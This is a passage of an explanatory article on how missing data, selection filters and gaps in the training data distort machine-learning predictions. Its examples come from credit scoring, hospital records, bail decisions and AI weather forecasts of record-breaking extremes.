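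The indicator column helped even when the values were deleted completely at random, so that a blank was unrelated to the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that it works as a switch, which makes sudden jumps like the one from 5% to 9% easier to learn. To check that the benefit didn't come just from knowing how many values were missing, they shuffled each row's indicators among the columns. The shuffled version made the neural networks' predictions worse and left XGBoost's unchanged.

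For a lender with a good tree-based model, marking the blanks is usually a better use of time than estimating them more precisely. These results only compare ways of handling blanks, so they don't show that blanks are harmless. A model that is missing half its input values can be much less accurate, however well someone fills them in.

### Which defects do the most damage?

In *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*, Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025) tested 19 algorithms on tables that they had degraded in six ways. They added blanks, wrong input values, wrong outcomes, duplicate rows and inconsistent names for the same category, and they made some outcomes more common than others. They degraded the training data, the test data, or both.

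An earlier version of the study (2022) gives detailed results for five classification algorithms and three datasets: 1,000 German loans, a survey of 1,473 Indonesian women about contraception, and 7,032 records of telephone customers who might cancel their contracts. Blanks in the training data alone did little harm. The main exception was the support vector machine, whose performance on the telephone data fell sharply once more than half the values were missing. Blanks in the test data alone did much more damage, and when the most values were missing, the models did worse than a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. The damage was smaller if the training data had blanks too. A model trained only on complete records cannot learn what the placeholder for a blank means.

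The effect of wrong input values depended on the dataset. In the contraception survey, the models' scores stayed fairly steady until data quality had fallen by about a fifth, then dropped quickly. With the loan data, even a little noise in the training data cut the neural network's score by more than 10% but had little effect on the other algorithms. When the errors were only in the test data, halving its quality lowered the linear models' scores by about 10%. Inconsistent category names usually did little harm.

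These results suggest that the lender should prepare its training data and new applications in the same way. However, *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* reports that using the same cleaning method for both training and test data doesn't always give the best results, and that the method used for the test data can matter far more than the one used for the training data. The lender therefore has to test the combination of methods it plans to use.

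#### Blanks and wrong outcomes in credit data

Wrong outcomes are a more serious problem in training, because the outcome is what the model is learning to predict. In *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, Maurino (2025) trained common models on degraded data from a public dataset of about 32,000 loans, of which 22% had defaulted, and tested them on clean data. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model catches most of the defaults without raising many false alarms. Maurino blanked values in one column at a time, and the scores for blanks are averages over the columns.

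| Model | Clean data | 30% blank | 50% blank | 30% wrong outcomes | 50% wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Wrongly recorded outcomes make every model's predictions worse. The collapse at 50% is unavoidable, because when half of all outcomes are switched at random, people who repaid are as likely to be recorded as defaulters as people who defaulted. The recorded outcomes then carry no information about who defaulted.

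The apparent benefit of blanks is much less believable. Maurino suggests that mild damage may stop some models from fitting the training data too closely. But duplicating rows raised the score of linear discriminant analysis from 0.83 to 0.97, even though extra copies of old loans contain hardly any new information about borrowers. The models ran on default settings, and one scored only 0.16 on clean data, so the clean scores were probably a weak baseline. This result isn't a good reason for a lender to delete data.

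Both sets of experiments used randomly placed blanks. The database researchers Glavic and Salimi criticise this practice in robustness testing because it leaves out the worst realistic cases, such as blanks concentrated in one demographic group. A model might predict well when blank incomes are spread across all applicants but badly when the same number of blanks are among recent immigrants.

### Values of uncertain quality

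A recorded value can be unreliable, and a missing one can come with a reasonable estimate. For example, an applicant may have given no income while a broker has offered a rough figure. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, place such cases on a scale from a blank to a fully trusted value. Their system gives a neural network a blend of two codes, one for the supplied value and one for "blank". The weight on the supplied value is

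α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ measures how much the true values vary and σ measures the typical error in the supplied value. If incomes vary by about £15,000 and the broker's figure is typically wrong by £5,000, α is 225/(225 + 25), or 0.9. If the figure is typically wrong by £45,000, α falls to 0.1 and the network treats the cell almost as a blank. (The system applies the formula to its internal codes, not directly to pounds.)

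Leng and colleagues hid 30% of the recorded values in 11 datasets and used networks to recover them. Without any estimates of the hidden values, their method did about as well as four others. With estimates at low confidence, it usually did better. The average error for numerical columns fell from 0.640 to 0.609 standard deviations on a table of credit card customers, and from 0.941 to 0.835 on a census table. Some improvement was to be expected, because the researchers made the estimates by adding noise to the true values, so each one contained information that the rest of the row might lack. An income computed from the same applicant's rent and job adds no such information. Accuracy suffered when the stated confidence was badly wrong, which could easily happen if brokers rated their own figures.

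An organisation often knows only that a whole column is unreliable. *QuAIL* (Sabella, Archetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a reliability score for each column to limit how much a neural network can adjust its use of that column during training. On 50 datasets with errors and blanks in the training data, this improved average scores by 1 to 3% over an ordinary network, with the largest gains on small datasets. The improvement is modest, and the method requires someone to have scored the columns correctly.

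### When the blank itself is informative

In hospitals, a missing test result often means that no doctor thought the test was needed. In 2018 Agniel and colleagues reported that the timing of laboratory tests can predict patients' survival better than the results. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a later review, explains how. Hospitals routinely collect blood and urine early in the morning so the results are ready for doctors' rounds three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour often comes from a patient whose condition has alarmed someone. The time of the order therefore partly reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that nobody entered in the record.

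Sicker patients also tend to have more data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had been given anaesthetics. Those with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A researcher who keeps only the patients with plenty of data will end up with an unusually sick group.

Knowing which tests a doctor ordered is useful for prediction, but careful imputation can remove that information. If a doctor saw no need for a test and the blank is filled with a normal-looking estimate, the model's input no longer shows that the test was skipped. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that fills in missing values among 39 laboratory measurements before predicting complications. Some information about which tests doctors had ordered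 still reached the prediction model, so the researchers ran separate checks to measure how much it contributed.

The same information can mislead anyone trying to understand the disease. The review describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of sicker patients. A predictive model can use such a pattern even if nobody knows its cause, but only while the hospital keeps ordering tests the same way. If the hospital began testing every patient at midnight, a midnight test would no longer suggest that a patient was in danger.

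### When the cause of the blanks changes

The lender can run into the same problem. Suppose the people who left income blank were the self-employed, who had no regular salary to enter, and that their self-employment explains why 12% of them defaulted, compared with 6% of people who gave an income. The file has no column for self-employment, but the model doesn't need one, because a blank income identifies the same people.

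Then the connection to a payroll service fails, leaving incomes blank for 30% of the ordinary applicants. Their true risk is still 6%, but if nothing else in their records distinguishes them from the self-employed, the model puts it at 12%. A lender that refuses anyone above 10% will reject them all.

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are self-employed. Before the outage, only the self-employed had blank incomes. Now 2,700 of the other 9,000 applicants do too, for a total of 3,700 blanks. If all 3,700 received loans, 120 of the self-employed and 162 of the others would default, for a total of 282, or 7.6%. The model predicts 444 defaults because it still applies the 12% rate that it correctly learned from blanks before the outage. A larger model trained on the same files would make the same mistake.

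Retraining on data from the outage would lower the estimate for applicants with a blank value to 7.6%. This is right on average, but too low for the self-employed and too high for everyone else. The lender would also have to wait for those loans to be repaid or default before it had outcomes to train on.

In this case, the more elaborate imputation, which brought very little benefit earlier, could be the better choice. If a program estimates the missing salaries from rent and occupation, a model with no indicator column will probably score ordinary applicants much as it did before the outage. But it can no longer use a blank salary as a warning about self-employed applicants. An indicator improves predictions while the cause of the blanks stays the same, but can make them worse when the cause changes.

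The lender could notice this outage by counting blank incomes, since their share has jumped from 10% to 37%. A count wouldn't reveal a change of cause that left the share the same. In *MechDetect*, Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025) try to infer the cause from the data. Their program trains one model to predict which cells in a column are blank using the whole table, and another using the table without that column. If the first model does clearly better, whether a value is missing seems to depend on the value itself. On 101 datasets with artificial gaps, the program identified the right type of missing data about 89% of the time when it had access to the true values behind the gaps. When it had only the incomplete tables, it almost never recognised values missing completely at random, because the first model could see the blanks it was meant to predict.

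A form that distinguished "not applicable" from "not observed" would avoid much of the difficulty. When Leng and colleagues coded the two separately, their predictions generally improved a little on three tables to which they had added columns that didn't apply to everyone. If the lender had recorded "no salary" for the self-employed from the start, the model would have associated the 12% with that entry. The lender could then have estimated the incomes lost in the outage from the other columns, without marking those applicants as self-employed.

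## What does a model learn when some cases never reach its training data?

The applicants who left their income blank were still in the lender's files, along with their repayment records. The people the lender refused are a hidden exclusion, because the approval decision keeps them out of the training data. The lender still uses the resulting model to judge everyone who applies.

Let S be 1 for cases that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. The model learns P(y = 1 | X, S = 1), the probability of default among *accepted* applicants with details X. The lender needs P(y = 1 | X), the probability among *all* applicants with those details. Whether the two probabilities are equal depends on how the filter works.

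### When a filter does no harm

Suppose a lender gets 10,000 loan applications. Existing customers send 6,000, and 5% of them would default. New customers send the other 4,000, and 20% of them would default. The lender approves all the existing customers and picks 1,000 of the new ones by lottery. Of its 7,000 loans, 500 default, or about 7%, although 11% of all the applicants would have defaulted. But a model with a column for new and existing customers still learns the right rates, 5% and 20%, because the lottery reduced the number of new customers in the data without changing how likely they are to default.

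Suppose a loan officer interviews the new customers instead and approves the 1,000 who seem most reliable. Only 50 of them default, and nobody records what the officer noticed. The model learns that new customers default 5% of the time. If the lender then drops the interviews and lends to all 4,000, it will expect 200 defaults and get 800.

The lender could also refuse every new customer. Its model would then have to extrapolate from existing customers, with nothing to check the result against. Real lenders exclude whole groups. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) found that the American platform Lending Club funded nobody with a credit score below 662 in 2014, and that 66% of the applications it declined were below that score.

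A filter is harmless if selection doesn't depend on the outcome among people with the same recorded details (the "missing at random" assumption again) and every kind of case has some chance of reaching the training data. Giving rare kinds of case more weight helps when a model is too simple to fit every group well, but it can't make up for a kind that is absent. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on data filtered by past decisions, even when the data include everything the decision makers knew.

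### The model that learned asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted contribution from each detail. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

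The project was also testing a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account, the researchers asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

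In a hypothetical example, 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 10% of other patients die. Every asthma patient in the records had intensive care, so the model learns a death risk of 5% for asthma patients and 10% for everyone else, and it ranks asthma patients as the safest to send home. If a hospital sends 1,000 asthma patients home because of this ranking, 200 will die instead of 50.

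The file included all the asthma patients, but it lacked the outcomes the hospital needed to predict, those of asthma patients who went without intensive care. The later study's dataset recorded 46 details about each of 14,199 patients, covering medical history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the care that followed. Adding a column for intensive care would not have helped if every asthma patient received it, because the data would still have included no asthma patients who went without it. If a few had gone without it, they might have been the mildest cases, whose outcomes would understate the risk to the others.

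Nobody can calculate the 20% from such records, and the doctors' explanation may be incomplete. In *Transparent ML* (2017), a set of lecture slides, Caruana adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. If early arrival accounts for much of their high survival rate, sending them home might be less deadly than the doctors' explanation implies. The data can't separate the effects of early arrival and intensive care, and an experiment that withheld intensive care from some asthma patients would be unethical.

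The researchers knew how to repair the asthma error in a neural network, for instance by retraining it without the patients who had asthma. They still chose logistic regression, because they couldn't tell what else the network had learned. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, for example, and the network could have learned that pregnancy was protective.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on the second dataset. It has a risk graph for each patient detail and for a few pairs of details, and it sums the values from these graphs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. It also learned the asthma pattern, but a doctor could see the graph and flatten or redraw it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected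 the same cause but hadn't confirmed it. A redrawn graph reflects the doctor's judgement of the risk, since the data still contain no evidence about untreated patients.

### Outcomes known only for people who were approved or released

A label is the recorded outcome a model learns to predict. Researchers call labels *selective labels* when the outcomes depend on an earlier decision. The standard example is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a released defendant may return for trial or commit another crime, but a defendant held in jail has no chance to do either. A model that predicts reoffending therefore learns from the people judges chose to release.

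Judges also see things that the file leaves out. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but an employer has come to court to vouch for one of them. If judges release that defendant and detain the other, the program learns the risk of people with supportive employers and applies it to everyone with the same record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges use unrecorded information, the data generally give only a range for how an algorithm would compare with the judges. Getting a single answer requires the same two conditions as the lender's lottery.

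*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples of this common problem from diagnostic testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial audits. For example, a hospital learns whether a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders the test.

A model can also keep filtering its own training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which every model in a certain range accepts only one kind of case, and all the accepted cases have the same outcome. Retraining on those cases can't correct the model's predictions for the others, because it never receives any data about them.

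### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, a practice called *reject inference*. The crudest method records all of them as defaulters. Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on accepted customers, scores the refused applicants with it, and records those above a chosen risk as defaulters. Parcelling sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assigns defaults at random within each band, usually at a higher rate than among accepted customers with similar scores, and the lender has to choose how much higher. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when outcomes are missing not at random, the most relevant case, such choices rest entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test them with the lender's data.

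Credit researchers disagree about whether methods for inferring how rejected applicants would have repaid work. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others see moderate gains. Most studies can't resolve the disagreement because they test their methods on accepted customers.

Kozodoi and colleagues had better evidence from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on repayments, compared with 39% of its ordinary customers. Monedo usually accepted 20 to 40% of applicants, so if the two groups are comparable, roughly 73 to 84% of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind.

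The researchers trained models in ten ways and tested them on the random loans. Their own method, bias-aware self-learning, sets aside the refused applicants who are least like accepted customers, as well as those most like them, who add little. Of the rest, it labels only those whose outcome a simple model predicts confidently, adds them to the training data, and repeats. The table shows seven of the ten results. The last column gives the default rate among the safest-looking 20 to 40% of applicants.

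| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Defaults among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Record all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Ignore them, but reweight accepted customers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

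Only four of the nine corrections ranked better than no correction when their ranks were averaged across four measures of performance. The best one prevented fewer than two defaults per hundred loans. In simulations, where the researchers knew every outcome, it recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the filter. It helped most when lenders accepted few applicants. Recording every refused applicant as a defaulter probably failed because perhaps a fifth of them would have repaid.

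The best method also labelled people selectively, and most of its gain came from the step that sets people aside. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) takes a similar approach, labelling the refused applicants who most resemble people with known outcomes. Selective labelling of this kind leaves the most unusual applicants out of the training data again.

#### Why a lender's own records seldom contain the missing clue

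In the earlier income survey, work experience was related to income but did not itself affect who answered. Statisticians call such a detail a shadow variable. A lender would need a recorded detail that predicts default but does not itself affect approval.

Bücker reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000, 169 of which defaulted. In 2013, Bücker and colleagues used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable because it had almost no effect on approval. But it also had almost no relation to default, scoring 0.33 on a test where the usual minimum is 10. The 2013 analysis estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for a customer who would repay than for one who wouldn't, with other details equal. The new analysis gives a rough 95% range for that figure of 1.6 to about 600,000.

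None of the bank's 13 recorded details would have worked, nor would any of the six Bücker checked at Lending Club. Bücker proves that this is to be expected with a well-built scorecard, because the scorecard uses any detail that helps it predict default, and that detail then affects approval. The main exception is a detail related to default in a way the scorecard can't represent. For example, if the youngest and oldest borrowers are the riskiest but the scorecard can only fit a straight line to age, the curved part of the relation between age and default might still work.

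### Why a held-out test set misses the problem

Developers usually check a model on a test set, which is data they keep out of training, to see whether it has just memorised its examples. But the test set has normally passed through the same filter as the training data. In the invented pneumonia figures, the model predicts that 5% of asthma patients will die. About 5% of those in the test set die, because they had intensive care too, so the test confirms the prediction that makes the model dangerous. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that evaluators rely on data collected under the system they want to improve.

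*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which a lender's records can't show which of two models is better. The lender knows the outcomes for a quarter of its applicants, and half of that quarter defaulted. One model always predicts repayment and the other always predicts default, so each is wrong on half the known cases. If all the applicants with unknown outcomes would have repaid, the first model is wrong about one applicant in eight overall and the second about seven in eight. If they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed. The two models would still be tied if the lender collected more records of the same kind.

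With Monedo's data, Kozodoi and colleagues found that testing a model on accepted customers typically gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12. That error is nearly seven times the gain from the best reject-inference method, so a lender relying on such tests could easily pick the wrong method. The researchers cut the error to about 0.01 by including refused applicants in the test. They randomly drew an outcome for each refused applicant, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard, and averaged the results over many draws. This still depends on the earlier scorecard being roughly right about people whose outcomes were missing from its data, and in the simulations about half of the error in predicted default rates remained. The researchers still consider better testing more promising than reject inference, and estimate that using it to set acceptance rates could raise profits by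 about 8%.

Retraining can make the test results even more misleading. Scarone and Baeza-Yates's *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025) simulated a bank that starts with randomly chosen customers, then repeatedly uses its model to choose which applicants to approve and retrains on the enlarged dataset. Some standard performance measures improved from round to round while the data became less representative. Their follow-up, *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026), tested several reject-inference methods in the same kind of cycle and found that accuracy could rise while the models became much worse at screening out defaulters.

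### Finding out about the missing cases

A lender can learn about refused applicants by approving some of them at random. If it lends to 200 of them and 60 default, the rate among all refused applicants is about 30%, give or take 6 points, whatever the reasons for refusing them. The cost is 60 bad loans. In Scarone and Baeza-Yates's experiments, approving 2 to 5% of the refused applicants was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. But the bank would have scored higher on accuracy by approving none of them, so a manager who watches only that figure has a reason to stop the random approvals.

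Some of the strategies in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) limit the lottery to borderline applicants. This can reduce a lender's losses, but the lender then learns nothing about the people it refuses outright. Employers face a similar choice. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) treats selecting candidates from under-represented groups partly as a way to learn how good those candidates are.

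Sometimes another organisation has already recorded the missing outcome. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows the credit reports of both approved and rejected applicants, more than 90% of whom had at least one loan on file. The rejected applicants defaulted on those other loans more often than the approved applicants did. These records provide evidence about people the lender turned away, although someone who repays a car loan might not have repaid a larger mortgage.

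Looking up hidden outcomes takes time and money, so it helps to choose carefully which ones to look up. Mansouri ranks the hidden cases by how uncertain each outcome is and how much it would change the model's measured error, relative to the cost of looking it up. In tests on loans with known repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random. The ranking relies on an assumed limit to how much hidden and visible applicants differ, whereas a random sample can show whether that limit is realistic.

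Courts can't release defendants at random, but judges differ in how strict they are. If cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, the defendants a lenient judge releases include some whom a stricter judge would have detained, and their behavior can be observed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for judges and loan officers, but finds that an exact answer requires unrealistically strong assumptions. For defendants whom every judge would detain, there is still no data on behavior after release.

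In the pneumonia project, where an experiment could not be run, the warning came from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma. They could give it only because one of the systems produced its rule in words. The later model's graphs also showed a gap in the records. The heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Any doctor would question the asthma rule or a heart rate of zero in a living patient, but doctors are much less likely to question a false pattern that agrees with what they already believe.

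## Can a model forecast events more extreme than any it was trained on?

The worst possible storms are missing from weather records mostly because they haven't happened yet, rather than because someone excluded them, as a lender does when it turns applicants away. Climate scientists call an event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record. Weather is a good subject for studying this kind of gap because researchers can delete one kind of storm from the training data, retrain the model, and compare its forecasts with what such storms did.

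For decades, nearly all weather forecasts came from physics-based models, which start from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The equations still apply when a place gets hotter than ever before. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out that physics-based models have weaknesses in extreme weather too, because they approximate some processes with formulas that may suit ordinary conditions better.

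AI weather models learn from past weather. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI models, takes 20 variables, including pressure and wind, at every point on a global grid and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in gives a forecast for 12 hours ahead, then 18, and so on. A trained model runs at least ten thousand times faster than a physics-based one, and on most days the best AI models are now at least as accurate.

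### Deleting the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues deleted the strongest storms from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. The researchers removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out almost all the storms of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the data.

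A model trained without strong storms might do badly just because it had less data, so the researchers made a comparison set by removing a random quarter of the snapshots while keeping all the strong storms. They made two more sets by removing strong storms from the Western Pacific only or the North Atlantic only. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each reduced set and five on the full data, 25 models in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

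| Training data | Strong tropical cyclones included | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | All | About the same |
| Strong storms removed worldwide | None | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin | Those in other basins | In between, for storms in that basin |

Models trained without strong storms failed to predict how intense Hurricane Lee would become in 2023, when its winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. When strong storms worldwide were removed from the training data, every forecast had Lee weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980. Anyone relying on these forecasts would have prepared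 for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. When the researchers started the forecasts later, with storms already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, these models predicted that the storms would weaken.

The same models were as good as the others at predicting cyclone paths, the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms, and global weather in general. Category 5 storms are so rare that they hardly affect a global average, so a developer who checked only the usual scores would not have noticed the failure.

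These models' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas a tropical cyclone gets it from heat released when water vapor condenses in rising air. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm. The researchers think these differences explain why the examples from outside the tropics didn't help.

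Training on strong tropical cyclones from other oceans did help. Models trained without any from the Western Pacific still predicted that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and they forecast three of them about as well as models trained on the full data. This was somewhat surprising, because the input implicitly shows where a storm is, and a model could have learned that strong cyclones don't occur in the Western Pacific. Models trained without North Atlantic storms also did much better than those trained without strong storms from any ocean.

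A model could in principle forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on by learning the physics that weak and strong storms share. Sun and colleagues looked for one such relation, the balance between the pressure that pushes air towards a cyclone's centre and the forces that come from its rotation. None of the forecasts they checked kept this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre, including those from models trained on all the storms. Those models still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so their advantage seems to have come from having similar storms in their training data.

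The experiment covers one kind of extreme and one model, which the researchers chose partly because training it takes relatively little computing power. Even so, each of the 25 copies took about a week to train on four high-end processors. The researchers expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn similarly, but didn't test any.

### Dubai's record rainfall

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. The airport recorded 144 mm of rain in a day, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. ERA5 gives a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city. The highest value for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

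*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) checked the forecasts of two AI models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. It predicted about 41 mm eight days ahead, which was still a record. FuXi, a Chinese model trained on the same data, got the timing and place right five days ahead but put the peak below 33 mm.

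GraphCast could have done this by *extrapolation*, learning from weaker storms around Dubai how a stronger one would behave, or by learning from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call *translocation*. They searched the training data for storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north and found many with as much rain or more. The flow of moisture towards Dubai was unprecedented there but not in the Northern Hemisphere as a whole. They also traced which parts of the input affected GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai, and these stretched from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. So the model could have used distant weather when learning to predict Dubai's rain.

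This evidence fits translocation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't have the resources to retrain GraphCast without the distant storms. They found no sign of extrapolation. GraphCast's forecasts five days ahead were poor for the Northern Hemisphere's five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023. Each brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, and few storms anywhere in the training data were as wet. FuXi's low forecast shows that similar storms in the training data aren't always enough. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) also predicted the Dubai storm fairly well.

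### Record heat, cold and wind

Single storms can't show how well AI models forecast records in general. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each month and each point on a grid of the world's land, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind, although one heatwave can cover many grid points and so account for many cases.

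Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate. On the record-breaking cases, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), especially the shortest. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. The error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the AI forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, a limit that physics-based models don't have.

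### Judging a forecast only on the extreme days

Two groups of researchers replied in October 2026 that errors of this kind can appear even in a perfect forecast. Suppose that, given everything known on Monday, Thursday's high is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40 degrees. A model trained to minimize squared error, as many AI weather models are, should forecast the average, 38. Over many days like this, that forecast is too low as often as too high. But if someone looks only at the days that reached 40, it is 2 degrees too low every time.

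The error also grows with the margin by which a day breaks the record. If the old record is 37 degrees, a forecast of 38 is exactly right on 38-degree days, which break the record by 1 degree, but 2 degrees too low on 40-degree days, which break it by 3. The model therefore seems unable to predict temperatures above some limit, although no single number would have been a better forecast on Monday. A forecaster who said 40 every time would look perfect on the 40-degree days, despite being 2 degrees too high on average. Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes therefore rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

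*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) concludes that growing underprediction is expected whether or not a model can extrapolate. This removes one of the main reasons for believing in a cap on a model's forecasts, but it doesn't rule out a cap, because a model with one would produce the same pattern.

It also leaves open why HRES did better. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it follows one possible course of the weather and doesn't average over several. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that its smaller errors on records reflect this lack of averaging, not a better forecast. The example doesn't support that explanation. A single run that gave 36, 38 or 40 at random would also be 2 degrees too low on average on the 40-degree days, and its typical error (the root mean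 square) would be about 2.6 degrees, compared with 2 for the forecast of 38. To do better on those days, the run must contain extra information about the outcome, lean towards extremes, or benefit from how the researchers measured the error.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma, so they counted false alarms as well as missed records. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on the cases where both had predicted a record. HRES did better in each of these checks.

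### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

The problem goes away if a forecast gives probabilities and researchers score it on every day, including days when no record is broken. Forecasters get these probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated probability of a new record is 30%. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. A 30% forecast therefore scores 0.49 or 0.09. Exaggerating the chance of a record makes a forecaster's average score worse, because the harm to the score on ordinary days outweighs the improvement on extreme ones.

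Van Velthoven and colleagues compared how well four AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast record-breaking weather on land in 2022, taking the records from 1979 to 2021. Their main measure scores forecasts on both whether a record is broken and by how much. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than ECMWF's for record heat and 34 to 41% better for record cold. Ten days ahead, they scored only 2 to 10% better for heat and 9 to 17% better for cold. For wind, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19% better two days ahead, while the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse.

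They then tested thresholds well beyond the old records, setting the margin in standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in each month's extreme. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI ensembles' lead in forecasting heat two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62%. They generally kept a lead for cold. Their lead shrank for wind, and at ten days ahead, two of the three ensembles that had led at the old record fell about 5% behind ECMWF's.

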